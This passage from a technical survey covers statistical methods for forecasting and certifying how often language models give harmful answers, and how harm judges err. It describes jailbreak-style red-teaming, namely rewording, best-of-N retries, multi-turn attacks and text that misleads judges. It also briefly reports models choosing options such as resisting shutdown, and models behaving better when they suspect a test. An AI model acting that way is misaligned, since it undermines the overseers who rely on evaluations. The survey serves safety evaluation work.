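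Let Q(n) be the harm probability that only one prompt in n reaches. It is roughly the highest value to expect among n prompts. Jones and colleagues first convert each harm probability h to a score that rises with h:

ψ = −ln(−ln h)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores follow a simple pattern. The logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a straight line:

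ln P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a below zero

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n and solving for the harm probability gives

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where k = −1/a and C is a constant.

For example, suppose one test prompt in 100 has a harm probability of at least 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and under the formula it shrinks by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

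| Prompts | Highest harm probability to expect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | Test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | Test |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | Forecast |
| 1 million | 3 × 10⁻³ | Forecast |

With only ten points, the estimate of k is typically off by about a third, even if the scores follow the line perfectly. In this example, an error of that size in either direction puts the forecast for 100,000 prompts at 8 × 10⁻⁵ or 1.6 × 10⁻³, a twentyfold range. The formula also implies that Q(n) approaches 1 as n grows, so long-range forecasts would be too high if no wording could push the model's harm probability above, say, 1%.

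### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main test, a model without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of these requests and forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of up to 500,000 requests once. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which amounts to a log-normal model of −ln h. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

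| Forecast | Extreme-value fit | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest harm probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen harm probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (1,000 test prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The extreme-value fit is clearly better, probably because the log-normal fit depends mostly on ordinary prompts, which carry little information about the worst ones. But its average error is still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of forecasts of the highest harm probability were within a factor of ten. If that covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts improved with more test prompts, and 86% were within a factor of ten when 900 requests were used to forecast the highest harm probability among 90,000.

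The extreme-value fit's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Erring high is safer, but a forecast that is too low a third of the time is not an upper bound. The forecasts have no confidence level, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work.

They also suggest that the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. This may work, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase, and their experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase.

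### Fixed sentences as proxies

For most of these results, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing harmful information. They could compute this with a single pass through the model, whereas estimating the probability of any harmful answer by repeated sampling would take a great deal of computation for 100,000 prompts. The true probability of harm is higher than the measured one, because a model can word the same information in many other ways. The ranking of prompts may also differ, since some prompts make another wording more likely.

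The second proxy is the probability of a key word in that sentence, given the words before it. It can be much too high. For the pharmacy assistant, the equivalent would be measuring harm after the token "Yes", which gives 80% instead of 8%. The forecasts of the share of prompts above a threshold use this proxy, so their small error applies when an attacker can write the start of the answer.

In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 requests and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. The average error in forecasts of the highest harm probability fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. This is encouraging, but harm needs a probability of roughly 1 in 500 or more to show up in so few answers, so the range of possible errors is much narrower. The forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest harm probability would exceed 50% in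 three out of four cases. Angell and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed sentences with their importance-sampling estimates, which count any answer the judge labels harmful.

Jones and colleagues also tested a case without attackers. They generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and measured how often, in two-choice questions, each prompt led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned option such as resisting shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. They note that answers to such questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended use.

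### Rewording the same request

A test set usually contains one wording of each request, but users word the same request differently. Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 rewrite 309 of the StrongREJECT requests 25 times each (it refused to rewrite the other four), without trying to defeat any safeguards. They estimated the harm probability of every version by importance sampling and found that rewording often changed it by several orders of magnitude. The table shows two examples, a request for help demeaning someone and a request for help spreading hatred of foreigners.

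| Model | Demeaning: original | Demeaning: worst rewrite | Hatred: original | Hatred: worst rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.15% | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.14% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 45% |

The smallest of these estimates are unreliable, and picking the highest of 25 favours estimates that are too high by chance. But direct sampling confirmed that the worst rewrites really are worse. With 100 draws for each request in a subset of 100, the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

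The average harm probability over wordings can therefore be far above the estimate for the wording in the test set. If Phi-4's users were equally likely to send any of the 25 rewrites of the second request, the worst one alone would contribute 19% / 25, or about 0.8%, to the average. That is about 8,000 times the estimate for the original wording.

Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the 7,725 rewrites to forecast risk on the other 70%. If F(t) is the share of test prompts with a harm probability of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds t is

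1 − F(t)ⁿ

This is the repeated-draw formula applied to new prompts instead of new answers. Angell and colleagues report that the forecasts matched the held-out rewrites well at several thresholds. Unlike the line that Jones and colleagues fit, this formula uses only the observed distribution, so its forecast is zero risk above the highest harm probability in the test.

The split was also an easy test of the forecast because it divided the rewrites at random, so both groups contain the same kinds of prompt in the same proportions. The chance that all 25 rewrites of a request fall in the 70% group is 0.7²⁵, or about 1 in 7,500, so practically every "unseen" request had already appeared among the tested prompts with different wording. Holding out whole requests would better check how the forecast handles new requests, and holding out a whole category, such as fraud, would check how it handles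 a new kind of prompt.

### More draws for each prompt

Attackers can also retry the same prompt. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) forecast the share of prompts that produce harm at least once in N attempts. When N is large, this share depends on the prompts that rarely produce harm, because the others have already done so, whereas the forecasts of Jones and colleagues depend most on the worst prompts.

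Their method, SABER, assumes that harm probabilities follow a beta distribution across prompts. Its density at h is

h^(α−1) × (1 − h)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

where α and β set the shape and B(α, β), the beta function, makes the total probability 1. By the repeated-draw formula, a prompt with harm probability h gets through N independent draws without harm with probability (1 − h)ᴺ. Averaging over prompts gives

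share without harm = ∫ (1 − h)ᴺ × h^(α−1) × (1 − h)^(β−1) dh / B(α, β) = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

The factor (1 − h)ᴺ only raises the exponent of (1 − h) from β − 1 to β + N − 1, so the integral is another beta function. For large N the result is close to

[Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Hughes and colleagues had already observed such a power law in attack data in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), and the formula identifies its exponent as α.

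When α is 1, the exact share of prompts still without harm after N draws is β / (β + N). With β = 9, the average harm probability is 10%, and the share after 91 draws is 9%. If every prompt had a harm probability of 10%, the share would be only 0.007%. A smaller α means more prompts have harm probabilities near zero, so the share declines more slowly.

Feng and colleagues estimate α and β from the number of harmful answers in n attempts at each request. Their preferred forecast then starts from the measured result at n:

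share without harm after N = (share without harm after n) × (n / N)^α

If 30% of requests have produced no harm after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 0.30 × 0.1^0.3, or 15%.

Feng and colleagues tested their forecast on 159 HarmBench requests with three automated attack methods, two models and two judges. For each attempt, they sampled a new attacker's prompt, model answer and judge's verdict. They used 100 attempts to forecast the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points across the twelve combinations of method, model and judge. (Their introduction gives 1.25, which doesn't match the average of the twelve results.) A simpler forecast that treats the observed rate for each request as exact was off by 12.04 points. It predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed, but a request with a true success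 rate of 0.1% would have no successes in 100 attempts 90% of the time.

SABER's errors were small, but nine of its twelve forecasts were too low and so understated the risk. The largest error was a forecast of 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%. The attacks succeeded on 72% to 100% of requests within 1,000 attempts, so the first 100 attempts provided plenty of successes for estimating α. If harm were rare, most counts would be zero and the estimate would depend on a handful of requests.

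The beta distribution also implies that every request eventually produces harm. Feng and colleagues offer a variant in which some share of requests never does, but 100 attempts are barely enough to distinguish a harm probability of zero from one of 10⁻⁵. Suppose 20% of requests are still without harm after 100 attempts and α is 0.3. Under the basic formula, 2.5% of requests would still be without harm after 100,000 attempts. If three quarters of the 20% can never produce harm, the actual share would be at least 15%.

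### Certificates for conversations

In a conversation, later questions can depend on earlier answers, so a tester has to sample whole conversations. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) do this with their C3LLM method in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*. For each of 68 harmful goals in chemistry and biology or cybercrime, they assembled 100 related questions and defined four probability distributions over sequences of them. One picks questions at random and sometimes adds text designed to defeat safety training. Two follow chains of similar questions, and the fourth chooses each question partly by whether the model refused the last one.

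For each distribution, GPT-4o judged whether any answer in 50 randomly drawn conversations was catastrophic. The Clopper–Pearson method gave a 95% confidence interval for the probability that a random conversation from that distribution leads to such an answer. The table shows the median limits of these intervals over the 40 cybercrime goals.

| Model | Random questions | Questions that adapt to refusals |
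|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 56.5–83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

These intervals need no assumption about the shape of the risk, and 50 conversations are enough even though billions of sequences are possible. However, each certificate applies only to the distribution its conversations were sampled from. Claude Sonnet 4 looks fairly safe against random questions and much less so against adaptive ones, while DeepSeek-R1 shows the opposite pattern. Neither distribution represents the questions that ordinary users ask.

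The lower limits are more useful than the upper ones. A lower limit of 72% is strong evidence of a problem, but even 50 harmless conversations leave an upper limit of 7.1%. Getting it below 1% would take 368 harmless conversations. The 68 goals, four distributions and six models give 1,632 intervals, so at 95% confidence each, as many as 80 or so could miss the true value.

Wang and colleagues found that the certified lower limits on the rate of harmful conversations were often more than 5 percentage points above the harm rate for the same questions sent one at a time. They conclude that single-question tests underestimate risk. Earlier turns seem to make some models less likely to refuse, but part of the gap would exist anyway, because a conversation counts as harmful if any of its answers is, so each extra question adds another chance of harm.

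A developer could instead certify each turn and multiply the probabilities, as with per-token limits. This product shrinks exponentially with the number of turns, so a 99% guarantee per turn gives only a 61% guarantee that all 50 turns of a conversation are safe. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) aims to improve on this by grouping stretches of conversation into modes and bounding the risk along the worst route between them. The bound is presumably only as reliable as the method's account of the routes users can take.

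### What changes after release

All these methods assume that the prompts in deployment come from the distribution that the tester sampled. If the mix of prompts shifts by a known amount, there is a limit to the added harm. Let P be the mix in the test, P′ the mix in deployment and H the highest harm probability of any prompt. Then

average harm under P′ ≤ average harm under P + H × TV(P, P′)

where TV is the total variation distance, here the total share of traffic that moves from some prompts to others. The reasoning is the same as for a change of decoding setting. When the pharmacy's alcohol questions rise from 5% to 15% of traffic, TV is 0.10 and H is 0.08, so the bound is 0.5% + 0.8% = 1.3%, which is exactly the new rate. An operator who doesn't know H has to use 1, and the bound becomes 10.5%. The likelihood-ratio bound also works here. No prompt becomes more than three times as common,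 so the rate can at most triple, to 1.5%.

Untested kinds of prompts are the biggest threat to very low limits. With H = 1, replacing one prompt in a million with an untested kind can add 10⁻⁶ to the average harm rate, doubling a certified rate of 10⁻⁶. The size of the shift is also hard to measure. Two samples of free text share few prompts even when they come from the same source, so a direct comparison would suggest an enormous shift. An operator can compare the share of each topic instead, but that works only if the harm probability within each topic stays the same, and the rewriting experiment suggests that it may not.

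Users who adapt their prompts cause a more extreme shift. Someone who tries 25 wordings and finds one that produces harmful output may then send only that one. Jones and colleagues study only attackers who don't adapt, and C3LLM covers one fixed way of adapting. A limit that covers every possible strategy has to hold for every prompt and every conversation history. If each answer has a harm probability of at most ε under all these conditions, the probability of harm in n attempts is at most n × ε, however the user chooses them.

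The forecasts for repeated draws also assume the draws are independent. Suppose a prompt has a harm probability of 0.1% and 1,000 users send it. If the service generates a new answer for each user, the chance that at least one gets a harmful answer is 63%. If the service stores its first answer and reuses it, that chance is 0.1%, but if that answer is harmful, all 1,000 users get it. The expected number of harmful answers is one in both cases.

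A new model version, system prompt or decoding setting can change the harm probability of every prompt. A previously fitted α or forecast of the worst prompt then describes the old system, so the developer has to measure again.

### Replaying real traffic

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes one way to do this before release. The new model writes the next answer in recent real conversations with the old model, and the researchers count how often it misbehaves. This removes much of the mismatch between test prompts and real ones. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes an analysis of about 1.3 million conversations with models from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4, covering 20 kinds of undesired behaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at real usage data, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI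 researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

For behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Predicting the rate itself was harder. Compared with assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one, the replay had a lower error for 8 of the 11 behaviours with large changes but only 3 of the 9 with smaller ones, or 11 of 20 overall. Even 8 out of 11 is not conclusive, since coin flips would do at least as well about 11% of the time. A developer doesn't know in advance which behaviours will change, so the replay seems more useful for detecting large changes than for estimating precise rates.

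Another advantage of replaying conversations is that models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as they did in real use, which was not true of traditional evaluations. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with real users.

Replaying old conversations with a new model introduces error because another model wrote the earlier replies. The new model might have answered differently, and the user might then have said something else. To measure this effect, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares GPT-5.4's answers in conversations that GPT-5.2 began with its answers in conversations that it began itself. A replay also can't capture how users change their behaviour in response to the new model. The paper's replay used only conversations from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and people planning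 serious misuse may be less likely to give that permission.

Sample size still limits what researchers can learn from a replay about very rare harms. Even if all 1.3 million conversations had been independent draws for a single model and none had led to harm, the 95% upper bound would be about 2.3 harmful answers per million. Outside researchers face a more basic problem because they can't access private conversations. In a separate post, OpenAI examines whether they could instead replay WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Those conversations come from a different mix of users, so outside researchers would again have to estimate how much that mix differs from the new model's users.

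## Errors in the harm judge

Nearly every certificate and forecast described so far limits how often the judge labels an answer harmful, and the true harm rate may be higher or lower. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, testing ten times as many answers produces ten times as many wrong flags, so the error in the measured rate stays the same. Testing more answers only narrows the confidence interval around the rate at which the judge flags them.

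### Flagged answers and harmful answers

Let p be the true harm rate. The judge's sensitivity s is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its false-positive rate f is the share of harmless answers that it flags. Every flag is either a harmful answer caught or a harmless one flagged by mistake, so the flagged rate is

q = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Solving for p gives a corrected estimate:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

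This correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from epidemiology, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language model judges.

Suppose the true harm rate is 10⁻⁴, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 10⁻³. Of a million answers, 100 are harmful, and the judge flags 90 of them, along with about 1,000 harmless ones. Only about 8% of the flagged answers are harmful, and the flagged rate is about 11 times the true harm rate.

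The formula recovers the true harm rate of 10⁻⁴ if the tester knows both error rates exactly. A tester who believes the false-positive rate is 0.0009 instead of 0.001 gets 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, and one who believes it is 0.0011 gets a negative harm rate. Each error of 10⁻⁴ in the false-positive rate shifts the estimate by 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, which is more than the true harm rate.

In practice, the tester estimates s and f from answers that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the standard error of the corrected estimate:

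√( q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁ ) / (s − f)

Here n is the number of answers the judge scores, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers in the labelled set. Raising n shrinks only the first term. With 1,000 harmless labelled answers, the second term alone makes the standard error at least 0.0011 in this example, which is 11 times the true harm rate.

Reducing the standard error to roughly 10⁻⁴ would take about 100,000 labelled harmless answers. Labelling 10,000 random answers and counting the harmful ones would do as well without a judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues find that a corrected judge has the greatest advantage over human labels alone when the true rate is near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini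 was on an easier benchmark. For a rate near zero, a judge would have to be almost perfect to have an advantage.

### Missed harms and upper bounds

False flags make an upper bound too cautious, but missed harms can make it wrong. The flagged rate is at least p × s, so if U is an upper bound on the flagged rate, the bound on harm is

p ≤ U / s

Three million draws without a flag give a U of 10⁻⁶. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.9, the harm rate is at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, but if it is 0.1, the harm rate could be as high as 10⁻⁵. If the judge never flags some kind of harm, unflagged draws provide no evidence about how often that harm occurs.

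A tester who doesn't know the judge's sensitivity s has to use a lower confidence bound for it. For a judge that catches 45 of 50 known harmful answers, the 95% lower bound is about 80%. That bound applies only to harmful answers with a similar mix of harms, because sensitivity is an average over the mix. Suppose a judge catches 95% of explicit dangerous instructions and 10% of subtle dosing errors. On a test set with 98% explicit instructions and 2% dosing errors, its sensitivity is 93%. If safety training then removes the explicit instructions and leaves the dosing errors, the judge's sensitivity falls to 10%.

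Training a model against a judge tends to increase the share of the model's harmful outputs that the judge misses. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) trained two language models using Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability of harm. It tracked the answers that Jev passed with high confidence but a second judge, Qwen3Guard, labelled harmful. When the reward was Jev's probability, the number of these answers fell in all 11 runs. In most runs, though, the harm that Jev could detect fell faster, so undetected harm made up a growing share of the total. When the reward was only 0 or 1, undetected harm increased in both runs.

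A judge's error rates can also differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examined this on exam questions, where the judge decides whether an answer is correct. For one judge on biology questions, the denominator s − f was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's. In one comparison, applying one model's error rates to both led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. Similarly, in a safety comparison, a model with a harm rate of 1.5% could look safer than one with 1% if the judge catches half of the first model's harmful outputs and 90% of the second's.

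### Human audits

The simplest remedy is a random audit. People label a random sample of answers, and the tester computes a confidence bound from their labels. This requires no assumption about the judge, but the human labels must be correct and the answers must come from the traffic that the certificate covers. It is also expensive, since a bound of 10⁻⁶ would take three million human labels.

A stratified audit uses the judge to decide where to look. People review flagged and unflagged answers separately, and the estimate weights the two results by the size of each group:

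p = q × (harmful share of flagged answers) + (1 − q) × (harmful share of unflagged answers)

In the example with a million answers, people who review all 1,090 flagged answers find the 90 harmful ones and eliminate the false positives. The remaining 998,910 answers contain 10 harmful ones. A random audit of 10,000 of these would find no harmful answers 90% of the time, and the 95% upper bound on the harm rate among unflagged answers would then be 3 × 10⁻⁴, three times the model's true harm rate. So the number of unflagged answers that people read, rather than the number the judge scores, determines how low a bound can be certified.

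Auditors can sample more heavily from answers the judge is unsure about, as long as every answer has a known, nonzero chance of selection and the weights reflect that chance. This helps only if the judge is unsure about the harmful answers it misses. In one human-labelled test set, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers, which an audit of uncertain cases alone would never find. A stronger judge may also miss such answers. In a stratified audit of 200 training outputs, people identified 10 harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed. None of the language models that Lee, Moon and colleagues tried, including frontier models, caught more than one of the 10.

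Prediction-powered inference combines a random audit with the judge's labels for all answers. The original version adds the average error found in the audit to the overall flagged rate. A refinement called PPI++, which Fiedler also tested, gives the judge an adjustable weight λ:

estimate = harmful share in the audit + λ × (overall flagged rate − flagged rate in the audit)

With λ = 0 this is an ordinary random audit, and with λ = 1 it is the original version. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor, but its precision depends on the judge. In the example, λ = 1 gives ten times the variance of the human labels alone. The best λ is about 0.08, which reduces the variance by 7%, so 10,000 audited answers give about the same precision as 10,800 would with human labels alone. When harms are rare and the judge raises many false flags, a stratified audit makes much better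 use of the human labelers' time.

The methods also differ in what they assume, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues show for the last two in the table.

| Method | Answers that people label | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit | A random sample | The labels are correct |
| Stratified audit | Random samples of flagged and unflagged answers | The labels and weights are correct |
| Prediction-powered inference | A random sample, which the judge also scores | The judge's errors have the same distribution in the sample as overall |
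| Misclassification correction | Harmful and harmless answers, which can come from elsewhere | Sensitivity and false-positive rate are the same on the new answers |

The misclassification correction is the only one that can use a collection with an artificially high share of harmful answers, which is useful when harm is rare. But it assumes that the judge's error rates are constant, and this is the hardest assumption to check. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of comments from scientific peer reviews, using error rates from 164 labelled pairs, and lists this assumption among its limitations. Its judge, GPT-5.4, made 3 false-positive errors in 94 cases, which is compatible with a false-positive rate from under 1% to about 9%. That much uncertainty may be acceptable for a common event, but it would make the correction useless for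 a harm rate of 10⁻⁴.

### How accurate safety judges are

Recent tests suggest that a good judge misses about one harmful answer in ten, although the results vary widely. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 answers. Of its 14 errors, 13 were unsafe answers it failed to flag, or 12% of the 112 unsafe answers.

Style alone can change a judge's error rates. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite 100 answers in other styles without changing their meaning. Human labels barely changed, but rewriting the answers as stories made three of the four judges miss more harm.

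| Judge | Harm missed: original | Harm missed: story | False flags: original | False flags: story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Each percentage comes from only 50 answers, so WildGuard's 2% is a single miss. The false-positive rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary traffic, where most harmless answers are easier to recognize. When the researchers added harmless text designed to mislead the judges, WildGuard missed every harmful answer.

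Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 judges which of two answers was safer. When the answers were identical except for an added apology, one judge preferred the apologetic version almost every time. When the answers came from different models, an apology shifted the result by up to 15 percentage points, the order of presentation by up to 29, and greater length by less than 2.5. Panels of judges reduced these biases but didn't remove them. Judges that agreed more with people weren't necessarily more robust, so a high agreement score on one test set is weak evidence of how well a judge will assess answers written in another style.

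The worst results come from answers that models gave under attack. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way round.) On a balanced subset, four other judges did only slightly better than chance. This sample is unusually hard because it leaves out all the harmless answers that the StrongREJECT judge got right. It also leaves out the harmful answers that judge missed, so the study can't measure sensitivity. The study corrects attack success rates by multiplying the flagged rate by the share of flagged answers that are harmful, which gives the true harm rate times the judge's sensitivity (p × s) instead of the true harm rate (p).

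These findings make it more likely that false alarms inflated the results of Angell and colleagues, who used the same judge and apparently the same threshold. Their requests were unmodified, which should make the answers easier to judge, but in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge was right about only 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's flagged answers to unmodified requests.

Agreement between judges can also look better than it is when harm is uncommon. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a check in which two judges gave the same label to 90% of 400 answers. But of the 75 answers that at least one judge flagged, both flagged only 36. Even unanimous judges can be wrong, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard each missed about half of the 30 harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, each would have missed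 only three or four.

### When people disagree

All these error rates are calculated as if human labels were correct, but people often disagree about harm. Cohen's κ measures agreement between two raters, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people, κ averaged 0.31 when raters labelled answers harmful or safe. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), it was 0.55 on prompts chosen because a strong classifier had got them wrong. Agreement is higher on clearer cases. In *IndicSafe* (2026), κ between GPT-4o and people was 0.71 for harmful instructions and 0.56 for ambiguous prompts.

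A harm rate therefore depends on the rule for combining labels. If three raters each have an independent one-in-three chance of calling a borderline answer harmful, a majority will call it harmful 26% of the time, and at least one rater will do so 70% of the time. A detailed written policy helps raters agree. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three language models that read the same definitions agreed unanimously more often than three people did, but this doesn't show that the models' labels were accurate.

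Correcting the labels can itself introduce bias. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that 77% of its safety classifier's apparent misses were labelling errors in the benchmark. This may well be true, but the paper re-examined only cases where the classifier disagreed with the benchmark. Wrong labels that the classifier matched still counted as successes, so such corrections can only improve its score.

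### The spacing of severity scores

With graded scores, CVaR and the mean both depend on the gaps between severity levels as well as their order. Suppose the worst 1% of model C's answers are all at level 3 on a five-level scale, while three quarters of model D's worst 1% are at level 2 and one quarter are at level 5.

| Scores for levels 1 to 5 | CVaR of model C | CVaR of model D |
|---|---|---|
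| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 2.75 |
| 0, 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | 10 | 251 |

Both sets of scores rank individual answers identically, but D looks slightly safer under the first and far more dangerous under the second. Comparisons by VaR or stochastic dominance depend only on the order of the levels, so changing the spacing doesn't affect which model looks safer.

Preference training doesn't put the right spacing between harm scores. In the usual statistical model of preferences, the chance that a rater judges one answer worse than another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. A gap of 3 means that about 95% of raters agree which answer is worse. If 95% judge an insult worse than a polite reply, and 95% judge a fatal dose worse than an insult, the insult's score is exactly halfway between the other two. Chen and colleagues write that such rewards capture only the order of answers.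 This isn't strictly true, because noisy preferences also determine a spacing, but that spacing measures agreement among raters rather than damage. The safe/unsafe labels in Safe RLHF fix the zero point of the cost scale but don't correct its spacing.

Calibrating the judge against human ratings gives it the raters' spacing between scores, which also varies. The four raters in *DisaBench* ranked categories of harm almost identically, yet their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4. In *StereoTales* (2026), average harm ratings from 23 language models had a standard deviation of 0.76, compared with 0.59 for those from people, so a CVaR limit chosen on one scale wouldn't mean the same on the other. Some scales measure something other than damage. The five levels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* measure how fully the model complied, so full compliance with a minor request scores higher than partial help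 with a serious crime.

A developer can avoid choosing a spacing between harm levels by limiting the harm rate at each level, meaning the share of answers at or above it. The limit might be 1% at level 3 and one in a million at level 5. But the strictest limit depends on labels at the top of the scale, where raters may disagree. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) found high agreement among raters overall but more than 20% disagreement over the most harmful answers from one of the models it tested.
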